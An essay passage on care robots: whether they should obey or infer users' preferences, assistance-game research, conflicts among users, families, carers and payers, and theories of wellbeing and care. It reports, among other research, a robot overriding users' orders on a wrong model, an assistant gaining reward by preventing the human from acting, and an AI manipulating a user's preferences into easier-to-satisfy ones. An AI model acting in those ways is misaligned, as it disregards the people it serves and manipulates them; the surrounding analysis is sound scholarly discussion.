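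People mostly give a care robot orders, which contain more information than a yes or a no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and does what it estimates she would like best.

If every order a user gives is the best one for her, the robot that best infers her preferences obeys them all. If she sometimes errs at random, that robot does better on average than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct. For example, a woman who has asked for decaf coffee every afternoon for a month might today ask for "coffee". A robot that infers her preferences might bring decaf, and it would be right if she had left out the word "decaf" by mistake.

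The robot gains an advantage only by disobeying, since following an order achieves exactly what the order is worth. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It could eventually gain a larger advantage with an erratic person than with a reliable one, but this took longer because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

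A wrong model can reverse the result. Suppose the woman's sister is coming this afternoon and drinks ordinary coffee. If the robot's model doesn't account for visitors, it will bring decaf just as confidently. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out things that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extras did much less harm. They made the robot somewhat more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many considerations rather than too few.

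The robot may also be wrong about how erratic she is. This mistake can change what it does if it combines her orders with prior expectations about what she wants. If it takes her orders to be nearly random, it gives them little weight and relies on its expectations. A robot that assumes old people want quiet, and that this one is confused, would turn the radio down however often she asked for it to be louder. Milli and colleagues show that a simpler robot avoids this problem by ignoring prior expectations and picking the preferences that make her orders most probable. If its estimate of her error rate is wrong, all the estimated preferences grow or shrink by the same factor, so the same action still comes out best.

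They also propose a test that a robot can run on itself. The robot obeys its first orders, ten in their simulations, and checks each time whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have chosen the same action. If the model's choice often differs from the order, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

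The advice seems sound for care, perhaps more so than the simulations show. The simulated people made only random errors, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't behave like this. Someone with dementia who asks for lunch twice because she has forgotten the first one is making a consistent mistake. A robot that expects only random errors would take her repeated requests as good evidence that she wants two lunches.

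### What researchers have built so far

For years, assistance games stayed very small because finding the best strategy means planning for every belief the robot might come to have, and the number of possible beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) greatly reduced the computation needed, but before 2025 the games still had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting a particular kind of gemstone.

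Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a far larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, one of more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant learns to predict both the plan and the person's next moves, then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as chess programs do. Working with a simulated person, it built about a quarter of the house, while a standard reinforcement learning method built between 0 and 7%.

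Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating such a helper. The players were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest.

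The assistant needed a good model of its human partner. Simulated players that maximised their reward built houses much faster than people do and predicted people's actual moves poorly. The most useful simulated players combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. A care robot would presumably need comparable recordings of people with tremor, stroke or dementia, who may behave quite differently from one another and from one month to the next.

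In some of their experiments with the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, not the human's. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself. Scoring a care robot by the number of tasks it completes would create the same incentive, because the robot would score higher if it made the tea before the user could. The shared reward in an assistance game avoids this because a cup of tea counts the same whether the robot or the user makes it.

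*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) deals with a robot that its user cannot correct. The paper uses a block-building puzzle, but filling two cups on a tray has the same structure. The woman fills one cup, and then the robot fills the other. She wants either two teas or one tea and one coffee. She usually has a guest who drinks coffee, so the robot assigns a probability of only 0.2 to two teas. Today she wants two teas, and she fills the first cup with tea.

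The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. If she wanted two teas, she would certainly start with tea, and if she wanted one of each, she would start with tea half the time. Her starting with tea raises the probability that she wants two teas from 0.2 to one third, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so the robot makes coffee. If she had made coffee first, it would have made tea, so she gets one of each whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the starting probability of two teas is below one third, and that assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

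Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her action partly to inform it. If she had wanted one of each, she could have made that clear by starting with coffee. Since she started with tea, the robot infers that she wants two teas and makes the second. In the puzzle, this works whatever probabilities the robot starts with.

The guarantee holds only if every possible goal has its own action that signals it and using that signal doesn't leave the person worse off. Even then, it holds only in the limit of perfectly rational players. If the woman wants one of each but starts with tea out of habit, this robot makes two teas. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that responds more strongly to what people do gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is plausible if the person can learn the convention, but less so otherwise. The problem is most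 serious for people who can't talk, because a user who can would just ask for two teas. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested only the block puzzle, using mathematical models of the players.

No documented care robot in use seems to work like this. Robbie follows a protocol that people wrote, and AIREC's lifting controller maximises a fixed reward. The language models in newer robots are usually trained to give responses that people approve of, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this training doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants. The closest work is research on assistive teleoperation, in which a robot guesses the aim behind a person's imprecise commands and helps to achieve it. Such a robot might work out which cup its user is reaching for, but that is a much narrower problem than working out how she wants to spend her day.

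### Satisfying preferences by changing them

In an assistance game θ is fixed, so the robot can learn what the woman wants but can't change it. People's preferences do change, and a robot that lives with someone for years can influence them. If it aims to satisfy her preferences, it may find it easier to steer her toward preferences that are easy to satisfy than to satisfy the ones she has.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she asks it for fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys the fast food without guilt. She would be truly satisfied,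 though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Their simplest model shows when such influence raises a system's score. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one lowers the score by 100 points. But it also makes him like them, and each one after that adds 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time, its total is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third. A care robot could similarly bring a woman everything she needs and praise her for resting until she no longer wanted to go out. Unlike the robot with the fall-prevention score, it could then truthfully report that she preferred to stay in her chair.

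Designers might try to close the loophole by having the robot follow the preferences she had at the start, but then it would ignore any change of mind. If a widow wanted no visitors in the month after her husband's death, her robot would turn them away for years, and might even try to keep her from wanting company again. A robot that followed the preferences she would have developed without it would avoid some of this, but it could not help her develop better ones. Making the robot plan only a short way ahead would prevent slow manipulation but not quick kinds such as flattery. Someone could also decide which of her preferences are the right ones, but then that person, perhaps her daughter or the manager of her care home, would be setting the robot's objective again.

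Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or makes the robot too cautious to be very useful. Under their own most careful proposal, the robot may act only in ways that every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider at least as good as having no robot. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

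Making the robot less certain of what its user wants would not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues assume that the robot already knows everything the user wants, everything she might come to want and how its actions would affect both, and the problem remains. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Not all influence is bad, either. A robot that gets a reluctant man to enjoy his exercises has changed what he wants, and that may be why he agreed to have the robot.

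## Who should direct the robot when user, family, staff and payer disagree?

An assistance game has only one human, but someone with a care robot may also have a daughter, a nurse and a housing authority, each with views on what the robot should do. The European research project ACCOMPANY asked older people and carers how they would settle such disagreements. The project was developing a companion robot based on the Care-O-bot 3, a mobile machine with an arm. The robot was intended for older people who lived alone and could think clearly, but whose health and memory had begun to decline.

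*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 38 professional carers, and each kind met separately. Every group discussed the same four stories about people with a Care-O-bot. In one, a woman called Marie ignores the robot's prompts to walk. In the other three, relatives or helpers have their own stake in what the robot does.

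### Frank, Nina and Louis

Frank is 89 and frail. About once a month he uses the robot to talk about fishing with a childhood friend, and the conversation cheers him up for days. His daughter worries that the friend, who is older and ill, will die and leave him with nobody to talk to. She wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum. Frank says he is too old to make new friends.

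Nina is 70 and has had a stroke. She is usually polite to her friends, but she shouts at her daughter, who now dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Someone has programmed her robot to withhold help when she asks sharply, until she says please and thank you. This infuriates Nina, who wants the robot to help her however she asks.

Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, and he doesn't let it tell anyone that he has fallen. Recently he lay on the cold floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who already bring him food and do his laundry, took turns staying with him until he was well. They have since taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls and to block the poker sites where he often loses money.

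Different people bear the consequences of the user's choice in each story. Frank risks only his own loneliness. Nina's temper hurts her daughter and the cleaners, and Louis's refusal to call for help gave his daughters-in-law several days of extra work.

Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, such as safety and privacy, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. They also report the range of opinion without counting how many participants held each view. The groups are therefore better evidence of how people reason about such conflicts than of how common each view is.

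### Compromise, persuasion and pressure

All three kinds of group first looked for an agreement, but older people talked about compromise, informal carers about persuasion and professional carers about negotiation. One older participant thought Frank's daughter should show him the forum once and back off if he didn't like it. Another suggestion was to pretend to press the wrong button so that he came across the forum by accident.

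If no agreement was possible, older participants tended to think that the user's wishes should prevail. Informal carers expected they might have to give in. Professional carers accepted that they could not force anyone, but were less willing to make concessions. One said they would tell Louis that alerts were "the bare minimum", and that without them the carers could no longer support him at home. Louis could still refuse the alerts, but he might then have to leave his home.

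Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, note that the professional carers often objected to force because it was bound to fail, which suggests that they might have accepted it if it worked. A robot could make pressure more effective because it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. One informal carer saw an advantage in the robot's ability to work ten hours a day. Other participants feared that it would wear the user down until she complied, and they regarded this as coercion. Most doubted that a robot could persuade anyone the way a person can, by listening to an objection and answering it.

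Nina's robot met with more disapproval than Frank's daughter did. A Dutch professional carer said that nobody should use a robot to change the behaviour of a grown woman, and an older British participant found it frightening that a machine would not help her. The daughter and the cleaners do have a legitimate complaint, and Nina will get less help if they stay away. But a cleaner who walks out is protecting herself. The robot has no feelings to protect, so when it demands politeness it is enforcing someone else's standard, and the story doesn't identify whose. (When a robot may refuse its user at all is a separate question.)

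### Who learns about a fall

Draper and Sorell favour the user's choice in most conflicts, and the participants largely agreed, but falls were an exception. The predominant view in every focus group was that the robot should call for help whether or not Louis wanted it to. The usual compromise was a delay, though the groups did not agree on how long the robot should wait. One Dutch carer suggested an alarm if Louis had been in the same spot for ten minutes. Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose who received the alert, but he could not turn the alert off.

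Opinions about other information depended on who would receive it. Older people had few objections to letting nurses and doctors see health data from the robot, and one said there was otherwise no point in having it. They were more divided about sharing the data with relatives. One Dutch participant thought that if Louis's blood pressure readings went to his doctor, his daughters-in-law didn't need to see them.

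Professional carers tended to agree that relatives should not see such data. Some also worried about being watched themselves, and one said the robot could be programmed "to turn against me". Draper and colleagues reply that monitoring might protect vulnerable people from bad care, and that carers should not be able to veto it for their own sake. Letting the user switch the monitoring off wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an abusive carer could force the user to do it.

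Some professional carers also wanted to use the robot to check whether patients were telling the truth. One liked that its measurements could not "cheat". Draper and Sorell disagree. They think a nurse should see the robot's record only with the patient's consent, because a patient with a robot should be as able as one without to say she has been walking when she hasn't. They make an exception for serious danger. In their view, the robot should raise the alarm if, for example, a patient misses so much medicine that her life is at risk.

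The exception for danger is sensible, but it gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what counts as dangerous. For example, a nurse who wants more information can get it by classifying more things as dangerous.

### The family is more than one person

In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) look more closely at what the same focus groups said about relatives. Louis's daughters-in-law do most of the caring in the story, but participants in all three kinds of group often thought that his sons should make the decisions. Some gave practical reasons, such as the need to lift a heavy man or help him when he is naked. Others thought that a son has more right than a daughter-in-law to interfere in his father's life. If a robot took instructions from "the family", someone would have to tell it whose instructions to follow, and the relatives who do the caring might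 not be the ones the others would choose.

Participants' views also depended on the kind of decision. Many thought the daughters-in-law should have asked a doctor before taking the sticks, since Louis might then walk with no support at all. They were more willing to let Louis decide about his gambling. Two professional carers suspected that relatives who wanted to stop the gambling were thinking of their inheritance.

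Surprisingly, some of the older participants defended the relatives' interest in Louis's money. One pointed out that the children "have to pick up the pieces", and another imagined Louis losing his house. Jenkins and Draper agree that carers' interests matter, and argue that a trivial interest in playing poker should give way to a carer's interest in not inheriting debt. But heirs can generally avoid paying a parent's debts out of their own pockets, so they usually stand to lose only part of an inheritance. Draper and Sorell don't think this entitles relatives to control how Louis spends his money.

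### Servant, carer or food mixer

Participants often settled a dispute by deciding what sort of thing the robot was. If it was a servant, it should do what Louis told it, but if it was more like a nurse, it should not help him gamble, because a nurse would not suggest a game of poker. When informal carers in one French group asked whether it was an appliance, one answered that it was "not a Moulinex mixer" but a carer. Another asked whether a carer shouldn't do what the person cared for wanted, rather than what other people wanted. The first replied that a carer should also do what the person needed.

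Participants who called the robot a carer still disagreed about what a carer should do. Participants also changed the robot's role from story to story, and Jenkins and Draper observe that participants tended to pick whichever role supported what they already thought. If people choose the role to fit their answer, appealing to that role can't settle who should direct the robot.

Roles may be more useful if they are set in advance. Draper and colleagues suggest giving each robot one clearly defined role, even if a home then needs several simpler robots. Louis would know that the medical robot reports to his doctor and that the one he plays poker on does not. But much of a home robot's appeal is that one machine can do many things.

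### Does the owner decide?

Buying something usually gives a person the right to decide what it does. In *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (Robohub, February 2015), the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, asked whether this should apply to care robots. The robot might belong to the patient, to a hospital that sent it home with her, or to a relative who wanted to monitor her. In an earlier poll about self-driving cars, some people said a car should protect its passengers because they had paid for it.

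*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports 325 responses to questions about two patients. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. Jack is a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke and asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey thought a robot owned by someone else never should.

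When the poll asked directly whether a robot's obedience should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. Some who said it should not may have just let ownership affect their answers about Emma, but the published figures don't show how many. Respondents chose to answer a poll on a robotics website, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Still, the answers shifted a lot when only the robot's owner changed, even though Emma's thirst and the state of her liver were the same in both cases.

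The owner's claim to direct the robot is weaker than it looks. A health service that lends a patient a wheelchair can set terms, such as not leaving it in the rain, and can ask for it back, but it can't decide where she goes in it. Similarly, a robot's owner could have a say over damage, repairs and return, while the user stays in charge of her drinks. Owning the robot doesn't entitle the user to everything either. Louis could buy his own, but his relatives would still have to nurse him if he lay on the floor all night.

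The right to take the robot back gives its owner considerable power. Many ACCOMPANY participants thought that if a user would not cooperate with the robot's efforts to keep her active, the authority paying for it could reasonably give it to someone else. An owner with that right may not need to program the robot to refuse anything, because the user knows she will lose the robot if she ignores it.

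### Adding up what everyone wants

A robot that serves several people might look for the option that is best for all of them together. Suppose Louis, one of his daughters-in-law and his nurse each score three settings for the fall alert (the numbers are invented).

| Setting | Louis | Daughter-in-law | Nurse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every fall | −6 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Alert after ten minutes on the floor | −1 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
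| Never alert | +3 | −5 | −2 | −4 |

The delayed alert has the highest sum, and it is also the compromise that the focus groups favoured. A vote would instead choose constant alerts, because the daughter-in-law and the nurse both like them best. Louis would lose two to one, even though he has the most at stake.

Adding up the scores takes account of how much each person cares, but the robot can't observe that directly. If the daughter-in-law reports +12 for constant alerts instead of +5, the sum for constant alerts rises to 9 and the robot alerts her at every fall. Any report above +7 would be enough. Measured by their true scores, she gains 2 points and the nurse gains 1, while Louis loses 5. Louis could exaggerate too. If he reported −12, the sum for constant alerts would fall to 3 and the delay would win again, but the robot could no longer learn much from the numbers about what anyone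 wants.

Limiting the scores doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the designers rescale each person's scores so that their worst setting counts as 0 and their best as 1. If everyone reports honestly, the delay beats constant alerts by about 2.16 to 2. But the daughter-in-law can still get constant alerts by claiming that the delay is worth +1 to her instead of +3, which lowers its total to about 1.96.

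In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved a theorem about rules that turn people's rankings into a single choice. If such a rule can produce three or more outcomes, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues, who study assistance games with several humans, point out that results of this kind apply to a robot with several principals.

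They study a game in which people first make choices that affect themselves. The robot infers from these choices what each person wants, and acts to maximise their combined satisfaction. To mislead it, someone has to choose an option she likes less and live with the result. Louis's robot might similarly judge how much his daughter-in-law cares by how often she comes round when he falls, and ignore what she says about it. To convince it that she cares enormously, she would have to drop everything about once a week. But a relative with a job and small children may be just as worried and still be unable to come.

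Another remedy from economics is to charge people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Under the best-known rule of this kind, the daughter-in-law would owe 4 points for switching the robot to constant alerts, because the combined score for Louis and the nurse would fall from +1 to −3. She would gain only 2, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. In practice the points would have to be money, and a rich relative could then buy control over Louis's robot.

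Even if everyone reports honestly, the robot's designers must still decide whom to include. Louis has more than one daughter-in-law in the story. If two of them have the scores in the table, constant alerts and the delay tie at 7. A third would tip the balance toward constant alerts, and Louis would lose his privacy because of the number of daughters-in-law he has.

The theorem is a modest argument for putting Louis in sole charge, since nobody would then have a reason to mislead the robot. With the scores above, he would choose never to send an alert, and his relatives would bear the consequences. They could still bargain with him directly, for example by saying they would stop doing his laundry. That may be healthier, because Louis would at least know they were bargaining.

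### An agreement before the robot arrives

Many participants assumed that Louis and the others had agreed to some conditions when they accepted their robots. One Dutch participant said that someone who has chosen to have "that thing" at home must accept what it does. Draper and Sorell build their own proposal on this idea. The organisation that supplies the robot would explain to the user, preferably face to face, what the robot can do, ask which functions she wants, and tell her how to refuse or withdraw her cooperation. She would normally be able to stop particular people from receiving her data.

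The user could try living with the robot, and then without it, before settling the terms. If she later kept ignoring what she had agreed to, someone would go through the record with her and discuss whether to remove the robot. The discussion might lead her to cooperate, but it might also reveal that the agreement was bad.

Agreeing on a rule beforehand seems better than having the robot work out a compromise when someone falls. Louis can argue with a person about a ten-minute delay, and everyone learns the rule at the same time. An agreement can also give different decisions to different people, such as the medicine schedule to the doctor and poker to Louis.

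The main weakness of an agreement with the user is that she may not be free to refuse it. One British participant accepted that Marie should pay attention to her robot, but only assuming nobody had told her to take it or go into a care home. Another, an informal carer, wanted users to sign a statement that they were accepting the robot instead of a care home. Such a signature is poor evidence that the user likes the terms. People also change their minds, and someone who agreed to alerts may later hate them. The agreement therefore needs regular review, and the user needs a way to reopen it that doesn't depend on the relative or carer she disagrees with.

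Jenkins and Draper raise a related problem for designers. A robot with many settings can suit each user better, but a domineering relative can also change those settings. Fixing the settings makes the robot harder to take over, but also harder to adapt. Requiring the user to confirm some changes, such as who receives alerts, might be a reasonable compromise, at least while she can understand the question.

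### The same disagreements in a care home

Care home residents have less bargaining power, because the staff are responsible for all of them and the home usually chooses the equipment. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied a robot planned for a Swiss nursing home that would find residents, remind them of their therapy sessions and accompany them there. They interviewed 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders, and held two focus groups.

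Everyone agreed that a resident who refused therapy should make the final decision. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to change the resident's mind first, and the therapists wanted to know about any refusal. Some residents preferred to walk back to their rooms alone, one because they did not want to burden the robot. A caregiver objected that some residents could not judge the danger, and that for them safety came first.

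Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot let the resident go alone after some negotiation, and notify the staff so they can step in. This respects the resident's decision only if the staff usually don't step in. If a nurse comes every time, the resident can only choose between being accompanied by the robot and being accompanied by a nurse.

People disagreed more sharply about privacy. One resident said that anything told to the robot would remain confidential. The caregivers broadly agreed, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition, which may be just what a resident would confide. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for consent before passing such information on. Relatives did not want the robot to have information about the family or chat about it in the corridor.

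Engineers can sometimes reduce such a conflict. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research by Kim and colleagues on a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted to respect an older person's request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to keep watching. Kim and colleagues then designed software that analyses the movements of the person's joints without storing the camera's images. Caregivers still learn about a fall, and there is no film of the person undressed, so the person has less reason to object to the camera, though they may still do so.

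Conflict also depends on the robot's job. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. The caregivers were generally positive, especially about logistics and heavy physical work. They expected less work, lower risk and more autonomy for patients, but worried about reliability, human oversight and their jobs. Few people will argue about whose goals a delivery robot serves, but lifting is more open to dispute because what a caregiver regards as heavy work may be intimate for the patient. The survey covered caregivers, so it does not show how patients feel about being lifted by a robot.

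### Payers, makers and remote operators

A payer often wants a robot to save labour, but may not find out whether it does. *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) draws on the time the anthropologist James Wright spent in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots. A lifting machine called Hug was supposed to spare the staff's backs, but they stopped using it within days because it took too long to wheel from room to room and suited only a few residents. The humanoid Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions so that staff could do other things, but a care worker had to stand beside it and encourage the residents to join in. Staff also had to move, clean, explain and supervise the machines, so the robots tended to create work.

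This was one home, and its robots were older than those on sale now, but it shows that buying a robot doesn't give the payer full control over how people use it. The staff effectively overruled the purchase of Hug by leaving it unused. Residents can seldom do the same, since someone who dislikes the sensor on her bed can't put it away.

Makers want data as well as sales, as the chief executive of the robot maker Zeals acknowledged. Draper and Sorell's proposed agreement covers data for the authority that supplies the robot, for professional carers and for the family, but not for the manufacturer, although they warn that older people may see no benefit from the commercial value of data about them. Leaving out the manufacturer matters more now than in 2017, because companies train robots on recordings of people's homes and movements. A user may agree to a robot that fetches her glasses without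 realising that she is also helping to develop the next model.

Some home robots let a person elsewhere see and act inside the house. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores. When NEO can't do a job, an employee wearing a virtual reality headset can operate it remotely and see through its cameras. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it that year, an operator controlled everything she saw it do. The company said that owners would have to approve each remote session, and could blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits.

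These are useful protections for an owner who lives alone. But if a son has bought the robot for his mother, he may be the one who approves the session, even though she is the one on camera. An operator who sees that she is upset or in danger may also feel obliged to act, whatever the son has asked for. The agreement would need to cover what operators may do and whom they may tell.

Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues offer a way to classify such conflicts in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They consider four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. A robot that records more than it needs in order to help its user favours the developer over the user. One that reports every missed walk to a public insurer may favour society over the user, and one that lets Louis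 lie on the floor until his relatives have to nurse him may favour the user over other people. In principle the assistant could also favour itself. (Makers can also profit by designing a robot that people become attached to, which raises problems of its own.)

The scheme helps to sort out commercial interests, but it has no separate place for a family or a care worker. If Louis is the user, his daughters-in-law count as part of society, along with everyone else who might be harmed by his choices. But if one of them has bought the robot, holds the password and gives the instructions, a developer might well regard her as the user and Louis, who lives with the robot, as part of society.

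## What does it mean to serve a person's wellbeing?

People who agree on who may instruct a care robot may still disagree about what it should achieve for its user. Suppose a woman with diabetes has eaten two helpings of trifle and asks her robot for a third. Her command, preference, needs and interests may each point to a different response.

Suppose a woman with diabetes asks her care robot for trifle as a third dessert. The robot obeys her command by bringing it. Her preference is what she would choose over the alternatives. She may want something sweet and be just as happy with berries, or she may have company and not want to be the first to finish. She presumably also prefers to keep her eyesight, which years of high blood sugar can damage. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) defines a need as anything necessary for at least a minimal level of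 wellbeing. She doesn't normally need a third dessert, but if she has taken too much insulin and her blood sugar is dangerously low, she needs sugar at once, and fruit juice would work faster than trifle.

Her interests include everything that makes her life go better, such as health, pleasure and running her own affairs. They can conflict, and their weight changes with her circumstances. At ninety, she may gain little from avoiding damage that takes ten years to appear. (Whether the robot may refuse her the trifle is a further question.)

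### Four theories of wellbeing

Philosophers disagree about what a person's interests consist of, and many AI researchers leave the question open. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on giving AI systems human values, found that most of the papers don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Hedonists believe that a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain. A robot that followed this principle would bring the woman the trifle if she would enjoy it more than she would suffer for it later. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that on this view staff could look after people well by strapping them to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy on morphine. A robot that controlled people's medication might also drug them if it were scored only on their contentment.

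Desire theorists believe that a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. An assistance game fits this theory best, since the robot's reward is the satisfaction of her preferences. But people tend to stop wanting what they can't have, which philosophers call adaptive preference. If a care home never has anyone free to take a resident outside, she may truthfully say after a year that she doesn't care about the garden. A robot that aims to give her what she wants would leave her indoors, even if it had done nothing to change what she wants. Some desire theorists count only what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. That helps if she wrongly believes the garden is locked, but not if she knows the facts and has stopped wanting to go.

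Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Sparrow's examples include health, freedom from pain, friends, material comfort and beauty, and he thinks most people's lists would overlap a great deal. A robot following such a list would weigh the pleasure of the trifle against its effect on the woman's health. But it might keep inviting the neighbours round to see a man who has lived happily alone for forty years, because friendship is on the list. The designers could add autonomy to the list, as Sparrow does, but they would then have to decide how to weigh it against friendship, which is no easier than deciding how many steps make up for a fall.

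The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which looks at what people are really able to do and be. A robot following it would make sure the man could have visitors and let him decide whether to have any. The approach works less well for someone who can't use an opportunity. A woman with advanced dementia may sit in front of a full plate and not eat, yet on a strict reading the robot has done its job by serving the meal. Nussbaum accepts that for some people the aim should be to make sure they are well fed, with a guardian choosing for them where necessary. That is sensible, but it makes the approach an objective list again for the users who depend most on others.

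The four theories probably have similar implications for a single helping of trifle. They differ more over a woman whose robot brings her everything and praises her for resting until she no longer wants to leave her chair. If she is content, a hedonist would find little wrong with her life, and so would a desire theorist who counts only her present wants. The other two theories imply that her life has got worse, because she has lost her strength and much of what she could once do.

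### Care ethics

Care ethicists start from relationships in which one person depends on another. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto set out four phases of care that she had developed with Berenice Fisher. Caring about someone means noticing a need. Taking care of it means accepting responsibility for meeting it. Care-giving is the hands-on work of meeting it, and care-receiving is the person's response, which shows whether the work met the need. Tronto associates the phases with attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. She later added a fifth, caring with, which concerns whether a society shares the work of care fairly.

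Amanda and Noel Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) retells a case that shows how care can fail even if the physical work gets done. A woman visiting her husband in a British hospital found him close to tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she told the nurse, the nurse said not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. Changing the sheets would have been competent care-giving, but nobody had taken responsibility for bringing him a bottle, and the nurse's answer ignored how he would feel about wetting himself.

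The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's account into a design method in 2013. Designers begin with one practice in one place, such as lifting patients on a hospital ward. They list the people involved and work out how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness appear in that practice. Then they ask how a particular robot would change each of these four elements. Van Wynsberghe compares a robot that lifts the patient by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears. Both reduce the strain on the nurse's back, but the suit keeps her in the room, where she can meet the patient's eye and notice if he is frightened.

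The humanoid AIREC is meant to lift people by itself, so by this standard it is the more worrying design. However, the method is biased towards existing practice, because it defines good care largely by what good carers already do. Some users want to escape parts of that practice. For example, a man who can't get up until a nurse arrives at half past nine may care more about getting up at seven than about eye contact with the nurse.

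Carers may also lose something when a robot takes over. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2011 that looking after someone teaches people patience, empathy and how to give and receive help, and that a society that handed this work to machines would deprive carers of these benefits. Vallor doesn't oppose care robots in general, since an exhausted carer learns little except resentment, and a robot that shares the work may let her go on caring. The robot Robbie seems to have done something like this for Brenda Marquis, who still looks after her husband but can now go out. Sparrow finds Vallor's argument plausible but has reservations about its general form.

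The argument is a good reason for helping carers who want to go on caring, but a poor one for denying a user a robot. If a mother would rather be washed by a machine than by her son, his moral education shouldn't count for much against her wish.

### Can a robot care, or only deliver care?

In *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?* (2014), the Sharkeys point out that a robot may be able to hold someone's hand but can't empathise. Earp and colleagues take caring for someone to mean being moved by concern for that person's wellbeing for its own sake. They assume that current AI systems have no experiences, and argue that whatever such a system does for its user depends on the choices of the company that provides it. The help may stop if the user stops paying or the company changes the software. When an update to the companion chatbot Replika ended its sexual role-play,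 some users reported distress.

Earp and colleagues compare an AI provider with parents who hire a nanny. The parents can dismiss the nanny, but good parents would prepare the child for the change, and the nanny may have grown fond of the child. An AI provider has no such concern for the user unless it is profitable. This is a practical risk for anyone who relies on a care robot, since the maker can withdraw it without considering who will get that person out of bed the next day.

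A robot's dependence on someone else's choices doesn't by itself show that it can't care. Evolution and upbringing shaped human concern, and people don't think a mother's love is false because it has causes. The stronger reason to doubt that a robot cares is that there is no good evidence that it feels anything. The difference between robots and people is also smaller in paid care. On this definition, a nurse who does everything well but thinks only about her wages provides care without caring about her patients, though they may still be glad to have her. But she could come to care about them, and she can be ashamed of neglecting them.

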